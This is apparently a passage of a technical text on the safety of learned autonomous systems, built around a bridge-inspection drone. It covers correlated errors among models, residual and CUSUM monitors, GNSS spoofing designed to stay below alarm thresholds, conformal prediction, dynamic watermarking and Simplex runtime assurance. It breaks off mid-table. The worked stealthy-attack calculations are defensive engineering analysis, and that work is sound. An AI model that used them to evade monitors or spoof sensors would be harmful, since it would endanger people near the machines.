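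A drone whose detector only outlines girders, cables and people cannot follow written commands, so it is safe from this attack. General-purpose models carry this risk but also have benefits. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that driving systems built on vision-language models withstood most kinds of sensor corruption better than systems without language, though still not well enough, and were very vulnerable to corrupted instructions. Replacing a narrow detector with a general model may therefore make the drone more predictable in fog but less predictable near an attacker.

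### Shared errors between models

As with sensors, a vote among several learned models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In an experiment on conventional software, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two American universities write separate programs from the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million test cases. The results suggest that even learned models built separately may make the same mistakes.

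Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, and eight failed together on two of them. This was far more than independent failures would produce. Although the programmers had not copied from one another, they made mistakes on the same inputs because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

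The same effect can undermine voting among obstacle detectors. Suppose each of three detectors misses a cable in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, at least two detectors miss the cable in about 0.03% of frames. Now suppose that all the misses occur in the 5% of frames with bad glare, where each detector fails 20% of the time. Even if the detectors fail independently within those frames, the chance that at least two fail there is

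3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Over the whole flight, the vote is wrong on 0.05 × 10.4%, or 0.52%, of frames. This is still half the error rate of a single detector, but it is about 17 times the rate the designers would have calculated by assuming that the detectors fail independently.

Measurements on language models show that such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were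 becoming more similar as their abilities improved.

There is less direct evidence for models that control robots. In Chen and colleagues' tests, blocking part of the camera view hurt all seven models, which kept between 23% and 44% of their undisturbed success rates. All seven also did worse when their commands arrived late. The effect of motion blur varied much more between models, with one keeping 2% of its success rate and another 69%, so a well-chosen pair might compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. But these overall rates do not show whether two models fail on the same attempts, which a designer would need to know before relying on a vote.

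Valiaveedu argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent source of failure in safety calculations. The drone's designers should therefore measure how often its three detectors fail together, preferably in glare, blur and rain, before claiming any benefit from having three. They are likely to gain more by pairing a camera model with a sensor that works on a different physical principle. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it may detect a cable that darkness hides from every camera, although thick fog could hide the cable from the scanner too.

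## Detecting that a component can no longer be trusted

A laser scanner can make up for a blinded camera only if the drone stops relying on the camera in time. A *monitor* is a component that checks during operation whether another component can still be trusted. A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

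The *residual* is the gap between a measurement and the Kalman filter's prediction of it. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, describe the standard way to test it:

*r* = *y* − *Cx̂*

*z* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*

*y* is the set of readings, *x̂* is the predicted state, and *C* converts a state into the readings it should produce. Σ describes how much the residual *r* normally varies. The second formula squares the residual and divides it by that variation. Without a fault or an attack, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution with mean *m*, the number of readings. The monitor raises an alarm when *z* exceeds a threshold.

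The drone's horizontal position consists of two readings, east and north. If each residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 metre, *z* is the square of the distance in metres between the reported and predicted positions. Noise alone pushes *z* above a threshold *τ* with probability e^(−*τ*/2), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check requires a threshold of 13.8, which corresponds to a distance of 3.7 metres.

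If a spoofer suddenly shifts the reported position five metres east, *z* jumps to about 25 and the monitor raises an alarm. The spoofer can instead shift the position gradually, at half a metre per second. If the receiver reports ten times a second, the false position advances 5 centimetres between readings. If the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each reading, the residual grows until it reaches half a metre, where each correction is also 5 centimetres, and then stays there. This adds only 0.25 to the average *z*.

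After 11 seconds the estimate is about five metres too far east, so the controller has moved the real drone five metres west, where the girder is. The chance of at least one alarm during those 11 seconds is about 20%, compared with 10% in normal flight.

Common autopilots apply this kind of test to each sensor and ignore any reading outside a limit, which users can set in standard deviations. They cannot ignore the satellite receiver for long, though, because the inertial estimate drifts. According to ArduPilot's documentation page *EKF Failsafe*, the filter usually resets to the satellite position after about seven seconds of disagreement. PX4 also resets by default if it has no other source of horizontal position. Resetting is sensible after a passing glitch, but it also lets a spoofer make an obvious jump, hold it, and wait for the autopilot to accept it. PX4 has a stricter setting that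 avoids such resets while other position or velocity sources are working. Neither setting can detect a false signal already present at start-up, because the software has nothing to compare it with.

### False alarms and delay

A detector that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. If real attacks occur once in 1,000 flying hours, the operator will see 36,000 false alarms for every real attack, and will probably stop paying attention to the alarms.

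One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row before responding. If the errors in successive checks are independent, two false alarms in a row occur about once every 28 hours. They are likely to be more frequent near a steel bridge, where a reflected signal can spoil many consecutive readings.

Waiting also delays the response to a real attack. Suppose an attack pushes *z* over the threshold on half of all checks. A monitor that reacts to a single alarm takes two checks on average, or 0.2 seconds, while one that requires three alarms in a row takes an average of 14 checks, or 1.4 seconds. At 10 metres a second, a one-second delay means the drone travels 10 metres, twice the distance to the girder, before it begins to brake. At an inspection speed of 1 metre a second it travels only 1 metre in that time, so a slow drone can use a monitor that waits for more alarms.

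The designers could instead raise the threshold to 27.6, which gives the same false alarm rate as waiting for two alarms, without the delay. But the reported position must then be 5.3 metres from the prediction to trigger an alarm.

ArduPilot's failsafe triggers when any two of its consistency measures for compass, position and velocity stay above a limit for a full second. According to the documentation, a higher limit lets the vehicle fly further off course before it reacts, while a lower one can force a landing during an aggressive manoeuvre. In a real flight logged in the documentation, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite readings, and the vehicle switched to landing soon after two of the measures passed the limit.

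A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, makes better use of past checks. Murguia and Ruths define it as

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *z* − *b*)

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* passes its own threshold. The constant *b* must be larger than the normal average of *z*, or *S* will climb even when nothing is wrong. For the drone, *z* normally averages 2, so *b* can be 3. With a threshold of 30 for *S*, noise then causes a false alarm about once every two hours.

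If a spoofer drags the position at 2 metres per second, the residual settles at about 2 metres and the average *z* rises to 6. The single-check test would detect this on only about 6% of checks. In the cumulative test, *S* grows by about 3 per check and reaches 30 in roughly one second. The cumulative test is faster against this attack and gives far fewer false alarms. It does not help against the half-metre-per-second drag, which raises the average *z* to only 2.25, below *b*.

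### Comparing sensors with one another

A monitor can also compare two sensors directly. If the standard deviation of the error is 1.2 metres for the barometer and 0.5 metres for the laser altimeter, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 metres. A gap of 6 metres is very unlikely to be noise, although it does not show which sensor is wrong.

PX4 can run several filters at once, each with a different combination of inertial unit and magnetometer, and use the one whose data are most consistent. This catches faults such as a frozen reading. With two satellite receivers, PX4 instead uses one at a time and switches only if that receiver stops reporting or its position fix degrades. A spoofed receiver that reports an excellent fix would therefore stay in use, even if the other receiver gave a different position.

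Comparing two sources works best when one attack cannot affect both. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) compares the position calculated from satellite signals with positions obtained through network connections and with onboard measurements of motion. The check is meant to work even when some of these sources are missing, as they may be under a bridge.

Groups of drones often check for GNSS spoofing by comparing their reported positions with the distances they measure between one another. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, show that this check misses a spoofer who shifts every reported position by the same amount, because the distances between those positions do not change. When they reproduced one such defence, it flagged a slow shift of this kind only 1.7% of the time, less than its 5% false alarm rate.

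An outside reference, such as landmarks seen by a camera, can reveal the common shift, but references drift too. Suppose the reference can drift at up to *γ* centimetres per second during a flight of length *T*. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to tolerate a gap of *γT*. If the attack begins at time *t*ₛ and the drift happens to hide part of it, the gap at the end of the flight is *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − *γT*, where *v* is the speed of the false shift. The monitor can detect the attack only if this gap exceeds *γT*, which means

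*v* > 2*γ* ÷ (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the slowest detectable speed is 2.67*γ*, where *γ* is the reference's drift rate. Park and Yoo measured 2.66*γ* plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise, so a reference that drifts by 1 centimetre per second would hide attacks slower than about 4 centimetres per second. When they tried an attacker who adapted by starting slowly and speeding up, detection took 5.7 times as long. Common-cause failures, in which errors affected several references together, were worse still, reducing detection from 100% to 17% at a co-failure level of 10%.

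A separate monitor that analysed each drone's recorded filter residuals did much better. It detected the slow shift in all 20 simulated attacks at every speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, while the autopilot's own checks raised no alarm. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) later identified a sign of spoofing that can be detected without an outside reference. Signals from a satellite 20,000 kilometres away reach a small swarm as an almost flat wave. Signals from a nearby transmitter arrive as a curved wave, and an attacker who delays the whole signal still cannot remove the curvature. If the transmitter is at distance *d*, its signal reaches a drone *q* metres from the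 centre of the swarm later than a flat wave would, by the time light takes to travel *q*²/2*d*. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, that distance is 20 centimetres.

In simulations with 16 drones flying straight, the method detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second windows. It detected the attack in every window when the swarm turned and had receivers that measured speed very precisely. An earlier countermeasure reached at most 5%. Park and Yoo also let the attacker rearrange the transmitters to defeat their method, but this weakened the trace by at most 1.8%. The attacker can defeat it by moving the transmitters further away, but the distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width. A single inspection drone cannot use this defence because it depends on the width of a swarm.

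### Inputs unlike the training data

No physical model predicts which pixels the drone's camera should record, so a residual test cannot easily check the learned obstacle detector. A monitor can instead check whether an image resembles the training data. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Designers can monitor known limits, such as the lowest light level at which they tested the model. They can also use *novelty detection* to look for differences they did not anticipate.

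A simple novelty detector applies the formula for *z* to the features of an image instead of sensor readings. If the training images had an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 30 has a *z* of (90 ÷ 20)², or about 20, and the monitor flags it. Practical versions use many features, often taken from inside the neural network.

An image can look unfamiliar to the monitor without being dangerous, or look familiar and still be dangerous. Fresh orange paint may look new without hiding any cables, while a one-pixel cable can disappear against an ordinary grey sky. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found this problem in prediction tasks affected by COVID-19. Two standard tests detected distribution shift in every task, so they could not distinguish the tasks where the models' error guarantees collapsed from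 those where the guarantees held.

It is more useful to predict whether the model will perform well. In *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) trained "behaviour oracles" to predict this for object detectors on two collections of driving images, using simulated changes in the environment. Langford also simulated raindrops on a lens and found that a drop's effect on an image classifier depended on its size and position and was hard to know in advance, which suggests why such predictions are necessary. However, an oracle is itself a learned model, and its developers must choose which conditions to simulate.

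Monitors can also become outdated. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so the data used to define a monitor's familiar inputs may no longer match current roads.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into sets of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the sets include the right one. It needs a collection of labelled examples that the model did not train on. Suppose the drone's developers have 99 such images and want the right answer to be in the set at least 90% of the time:

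1. For each image, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new image, they keep every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a new image probabilities of 0.55 for "girder", 0.35 for "cable" and 0.10 for "clear", the set is {girder, cable}, and the planner should allow for both. A set with several labels is a sign that the model's output alone is not enough to choose between them.

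The guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model can be of any kind, and its probabilities need not be accurate, although a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets.

The 90% is an average over images, so the sets could meet it even if they were right for every image taken in clear weather and wrong for most images taken in glare. The symmetry also requires old and new images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A new season or an attacker who chooses what the camera sees can break this condition.

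Researchers have recently tried to replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption. One result shows that coverage falls by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If that distance is 0.3, a 90% guarantee falls to 60%. *C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a language model calibrated on school mathematics with a target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on much harder science questions. But nobody can measure the distance for a future flight, and an attacker who shows the camera something wholly new can raise it to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

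*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions and assumes that the appearance of each class of object changes only by a limited amount. In image tests, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) reviews other approaches, such as giving more weight to the most relevant past examples and preparing for the worst shift within a chosen limit. Each still needs an assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

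Adaptive conformal inference avoids much of this by enlarging the sets after each mistake and shrinking them slightly after each success. In the COVID-19 study, ordinary conformal sets with a 90% target looked sound in validation, but their coverage on later data ranged from 12% to 100%. The adaptive method restored average coverage under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative. The method also requires the right answer soon after each prediction. The drone might get that answer from a laser scan a moment later, but if the scanner also misses a cable, the drone may not get the answer until it hits the cable.

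### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the detector can choose errors that never trigger it. Murguia and Ruths calculated how much damage such "zero-alarm" attacks can do under different detectors. On the drone, an attacker who can predict the residual exactly could hold it just under 3.7 metres. A tenth of that enters the estimate ten times a second, so the estimate moves at 3.7 metres per second and the drone reaches the girder in about 1.4 seconds. Under the cumulative test, the attacker must keep the average *z* at or below 3 after an initial burst. In the long run, this limits the residual to about 1.7 metres and the estimate's speed to 1.7 metres per second, which roughly halves the speed of the attack but does not stop it.

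No detector can reliably catch some attacks. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) calls an attack *ε*-stealthy if no detector's chance of a correct alarm exceeds its chance of a false one by more than *ε*. If *ε* is 0.05, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch the attack at most 10% of the time.

*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) shows that stealthy sensor attacks can still push a system into danger if the system is unstable without its controller and strongly stable with it, like the balancing robot. The attacker begins with a false tilt reading that differs from the true one by less than the noise. The robot's real tilt then grows by itself, while the falsified readings show it standing normally. This result assumes that the attacker can falsify the necessary sensors, so an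 independent tilt sensor out of the attacker's reach would prevent the attack.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) shows how much hidden attacks can harm a drone with a learned navigation policy. In simulation, the drone flew to a goal among moving aircraft. An optimiser searched for false satellite offsets that harmed the flight as much as possible while keeping the residual test's rejection rate close to its normal 5%. The best attacks reduced successful flights from about 98% to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%.

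Four residual-based detectors, including a cumulative test, had discrimination scores of 0.50 to 0.56 against these attacks, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Two neural networks that monitored the estimated flight path raised an alarm in only 10–15% of attacked flights, though they caught a simple oscillating attack almost every time. Testing against the oscillating attack alone would therefore have greatly overstated their reliability. Panda's attacker had considerable advantages, such as repeated simulated flights against the exact policy and offsets that responded to the drone's telemetry. A real attacker might manage only a rough copy of this attack.

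### Secret test signals

A replay attack records normal readings and plays them back later. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recalls that the Stuxnet worm did this at an Iranian uranium plant in 2010. The worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor data and repeated them in a loop while it damaged the centrifuges, so every replayed reading was plausible.

Their reply is to add a small random signal to the control commands and keep it secret. A working sensor should then show the machine's response to it. For a system with one variable, *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) writes this as

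*y*(*t* + 1) = *ay*(*t*) + *b*[*u*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)] + *w*(*t*)

where *y* is the output, *u* the ordinary command, *e* the secret signal and *w* noise. The constants *a* and *b* describe the machine. The monitor subtracts everything it can predict, including the effect of *e*. An honest sensor leaves only the noise, with variance *σ*². A replay also leaves the difference between the old secret signal and the current one. If the ordinary commands match and the secret signal's effect is as large as the noise, the variance triples to 3*σ*².

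Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that malicious sensors in a linear system can remain undetected only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero. This holds even if every sensor is malicious and they all cooperate. The proof needs an accurate model of the machine, honest actuators and secure communication. The result also concerns long-run averages, so detection may again be too slow near a girder.

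*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to cameras. A learned model predicted how a compressed version of the camera image should respond to the secret signal. In simulation, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and an attacker replaced the live images with old ones. The monitor correctly detected 29 of 30 replays, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, but detected none without the secret signal. It also raised false alarms in six of 30 clean runs. The attacker could not observe the secret signal and did not try to adapt to the detector, so the detection rate may be lower against a more capable attacker.

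Secret signals make the drone wobble, which may blur its photographs. They are also less helpful against a spoofer who slowly drags the satellite readings away from the drone's true position. If the spoofer shifts every position in an area by the same amount, the readings still show the drone's real movements, including the wobble, so the monitor has to detect the small drift directly, as in the ordinary residual test.

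### How far safety can depend on detection

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) argues that an autonomous system must be able to detect when it is leaving the conditions for which a regulator approved it. Approval usually assumes a fixed list of hazards, but the machine and its surroundings change. The paper proposes giving the system a model of its own parts. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate falls to 10, the system can infer that something is wrong. The paper acknowledges that a sensor which reports false data on time is often harder to detect.

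The opposing view is that a design should stay safe even when detection fails. Hidden attacks and detection delays are good reasons for this view. Applied fully, however, it would require the drone to always behave as if every sensor might be giving false readings, and the drone could then hardly fly under a bridge.

The two positions are compatible if designers use detection to limit the harm from errors that the monitor misses. With the single-check residual test, either the monitor raises an alarm or the false signal moves the estimate by less than 3.7 metres per second. Suppose the drone also corrects its position every half second against a tamper-proof marker on the pillar. An undetected attack can then add at most about 1.9 metres of error, which leaves 3.1 of the five metres for wind and other errors.

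This reasoning requires a known relationship between the alarm threshold and the size of the error. The position filter has one, but the learned obstacle detector does not. The detector can miss the cable completely even when the image passes the novelty check and the detector's answer is confident. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety, and protection has to come from a limit on where the drone can go that applies whatever the detector reports.

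## Limiting behaviour with a verified fallback controller

Engineers cannot verify the drone's learned obstacle detector, but they can verify a much simpler controller that only brakes and hovers. Runtime assurance is a design in which a monitor hands control to such a controller before an unverified one can cause harm. The learned parts can then fly the drone almost all the time. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the fallback controller and the readings they receive, rather than on how well the learned parts work.

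### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance designs descend from the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues described it in *The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades* (1998) as a way to try out a new controller on a running machine. Sha made the case for it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe three interacting parts:

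- An unverified controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. On the bridge drone, this is the learned detector together with the planner that relies on it.
- A fallback controller does less, but engineers can prove what it does. The drone's fallback brakes to a hover.
- A monitor decides which of the two controls the motors.

The monitor's switching rule depends on three sets of states, which Al-Eryani calls the trigger set, the recoverable set and the safe set. Each lies inside the next. Suppose the drone is flying towards a girder at 4 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The safe set contains every state in which the drone is not touching anything. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback can still prevent a collision, which at this speed means at least 2 metres from the girder. At 1.5 metres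 the drone is still in the safe set but outside the recoverable set, because the fallback can no longer stop it in time.

The trigger set is where the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge. If the monitor and motors take half a second to react, the drone covers another 2 metres, so at this speed the trigger set has to end at least 4 metres from the girder. Al-Eryani warns that engineers often confuse the safe set with the recoverable set. A monitor that waits until the drone is about to leave the safe set will act too late.

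### The guarantee and its premises

The drone will stay in the safe set, whatever the unverified controller does, if five things are true:

1. The drone starts in the trigger set.
2. From any recoverable state, the fallback controller keeps the drone in the recoverable set, despite all the wind and other disturbances that the designers have listed.
3. The monitor has correct information about whether the drone is still in the trigger set.
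4. The fallback takes over before the drone can leave the recoverable set, even if the unverified controller gives the worst possible commands in the meantime.
5. The switch, the fallback controller and the motors work, and the unverified controller cannot interfere with them.

The drone is safe while it is in the trigger set, because that set lies inside the other two. When the drone leaves the trigger set, the monitor detects this, the fallback takes over while recovery is still possible, and the drone stays safe from then on.

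None of the five premises depends on the learned detector's accuracy or training data. The conclusion is therefore a bound rather than an average, and it holds whether the detector has been poisoned or simply makes mistakes. An attacker who controls the detector cannot break the bound unless one of the premises also fails. The third premise is the easiest to attack from outside because it depends on sensors.

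### The drone's speed limit

The drone can only brake for a girder it has detected, so it must always be able to stop within the distance at which detection is reliable. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is

*s* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 17.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, covering 5 metres before it begins to brake and 12.5 while braking. If fog cuts reliable detection to 12 metres, the drone has to slow to 8 metres per second, at which it covers 4 metres before braking and 8 while braking.

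This limit has no margin. Keeping 2 metres in reserve for wind and position errors lowers it to about 7.2 metres per second. A monitor that takes a full second to react lowers it to about 6.6, even without the reserve. The calculation also assumes the drone does not speed up during the reaction time. If the planner accelerated a drone flying at 8 metres per second by 4 metres per second squared for that half second, the drone would reach 10 metres per second and need 17 metres to stop. A separate, verified limiter therefore has to cap the speed.

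The designers also need to know the detection distance, and nobody can state one for the learned detector. Some conventional detectors do have a provable range. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a laser-based detector for cars that is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software. The guaranteed range for an obstacle of height *y* is therefore (*y* − *b*) ÷ *k*, so smaller obstacles require lower speeds. An obstacle smaller than *b* has no guaranteed range at all. If a thin cable falls into that group, no speed limit will protect the drone from it, and the designers have to keep the drone away from cables by some other means, such as a surveyed map.

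In fog, the limiter also needs an input showing that the range has fallen to 12 metres. If the drone has no trustworthy measurement of visibility, the designers should set the limit for the thickest fog in which they allow it to fly.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A drone can't finish inspecting a girder if it stops whenever it comes near it. A less disruptive kind of runtime assurance leaves the unverified controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe such methods as safety filtering in *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2023).

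One common filter uses a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive in the interior of the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin *h* may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls in proportion to the margin that remains. At the edge, where *h* is zero, it may not shrink at all, so a drone that starts inside the set stays inside. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the planner requested.

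Suppose the drone must stay at least 1 metre from the girder, and *h* is its distance beyond that. Let *α* be 0.5 per second. At 5 metres from the girder, *h* is 4 metres, so the drone may approach at up to 2 metres per second. If the planner requests 3 metres per second towards the girder and 1 metre per second along it, the filter reduces the approach speed to 2 metres per second and leaves the speed along the girder unchanged. At 2 metres from the girder, the drone may approach at only 0.5 metres per second, but it can still fly along the girder and take photographs.

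This example assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly. A better barrier function subtracts the braking distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *d* is the distance to the girder (or to the edge of whatever margin the designers want), and *v* is the approach speed. The barrier condition then limits the acceleration *u* towards the girder to

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh* ÷ *v* − 1)

With *a* at 4 metres per second squared and *α* at 1 per second, a drone that is 3 metres away and approaching at 2 metres per second has an *h* of 2.5 metres, and the planner may still accelerate it at up to 1 metre per second squared. If the drone is approaching at 4 metres per second, *h* is only 1 metre and it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more. Full braking satisfies the condition as long as *h* is not negative, so the filter always has at least one permitted command.

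That last property is easy to prove for one girder but hard for a crowded space. Between two girders in a gusty wind, avoiding one may mean approaching the other, so there may be no command that satisfies both conditions. Designers then need a smaller safe set or a separate fallback. The filter also computes *h* from the estimated state, so, like Simplex, it can fail when the estimate is wrong.

### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

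The strongest operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS takes over a fighter that is about to fly into the ground, for example because the pilot has fainted during a hard turn. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. When the two touch, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

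The design closely matches Simplex. The comparison with the terrain is the switching rule, and the roll and pull are the fallback. The system waits until the last moment to intervene, which keeps it from interrupting deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it.

Testers completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in crashes of this type. The US Navy is to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week, and Israel is to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские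 F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with F-22s, which carry a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. A count of saves also omits needless pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

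The premises of the guarantee hold unusually well here. The ground does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and engineers know how an F-16 climbs. The pilot is not trying to defeat the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. A false position could therefore make it check the wrong terrain. The record is good evidence that a monitored fallback can prevent accidents caused by an unreliable controller. It provides much less evidence about obstacles missing from the map, and almost none about attackers.

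### Experiments with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues applied Simplex to neural networks on two real machines. The first was a rotating arm with a pendulum that has to balance upright. The researchers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid,

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

where *x* contains the two angles and their speeds and *P* is a matrix found by optimisation. The left-hand side serves as an index of instability. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when it falls to 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, the monitor switched, and the fallback brought it back.

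This shows that the method works on fast hardware, but the researchers did not fully establish two premises of the guarantee. They checked the recoverable set by sampling its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unrecoverable states inside it, but acknowledge that sampling cannot prove there are none. Their monitor also tested only the current state, not the predicted next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. They left out the prediction because the timing was tight, and never saw such a failure.

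The second machine was a wheeled rover driving along a corridor. Its monitor used only laser distance measurements, which it divided into three zones. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

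The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The network ran in one virtual machine, with internet access, while the monitor, laser scanner and motors belonged to a second virtual machine that the network could not reach. This isolation lets the design meet the fifth premise on a single computer. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

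However, the side zones were too small to justify a general guarantee. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops. The researchers accepted smaller zones partly because the network's output could not normally exceed 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover still got through, a fallback should not depend on a property of the component it guards. The paper presents individual runs without failure rates, and it reports that dividing the sensors, ports and processor cores between the two virtual machines took considerable work.

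### Using learned outputs in the safety layer

Fallbacks can also intervene too often. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the Synergistic Simplex researchers, pairs a learned driving system with the laser-based detector and brings the car to a full stop when the learned system misses a nearby obstacle. The detector has no information about lanes, so the car may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces these unnecessary stops by passing information both ways between the learned layer and the safety layer.

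When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the location of the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The guarantee still holds because every plan has to pass the same check.

The opposite direction is riskier, and safety standards normally prohibit it, because an error in a learned model could then disable the layer that is meant to catch such errors. Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of which functions depend on which, and use it to decide what the safety layer may use:

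- It may use functions that are independent of the guarded one, meaning that neither depends on the other. Lane detection is their example, since the guarded function is obstacle detection.
- It may not use functions that the guarded one depends on, such as a shared step that prepares the images. One fault there could mislead both the learned detector and its guard.
- It may not use functions that depend on the guarded one, because this would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

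The permission has a price when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so without a safety layer, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. With both faults present, the chance of system failure is

- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no safety layer
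- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex

If *f*₁ is 0.1, *f*₂ is 0.5 and *f*₃ is 0.2, these come to 55%, 10% and 19%. Bansal and colleagues reply that the old design never guaranteed safety when lane detection failed, so the new one removes no guarantee. That is correct, but a designer who expects both faults to occur together should still account for the extra risk.

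The researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator by making the learned system fail to detect a stationary obstacle. They ran each design ten times in each scenario.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
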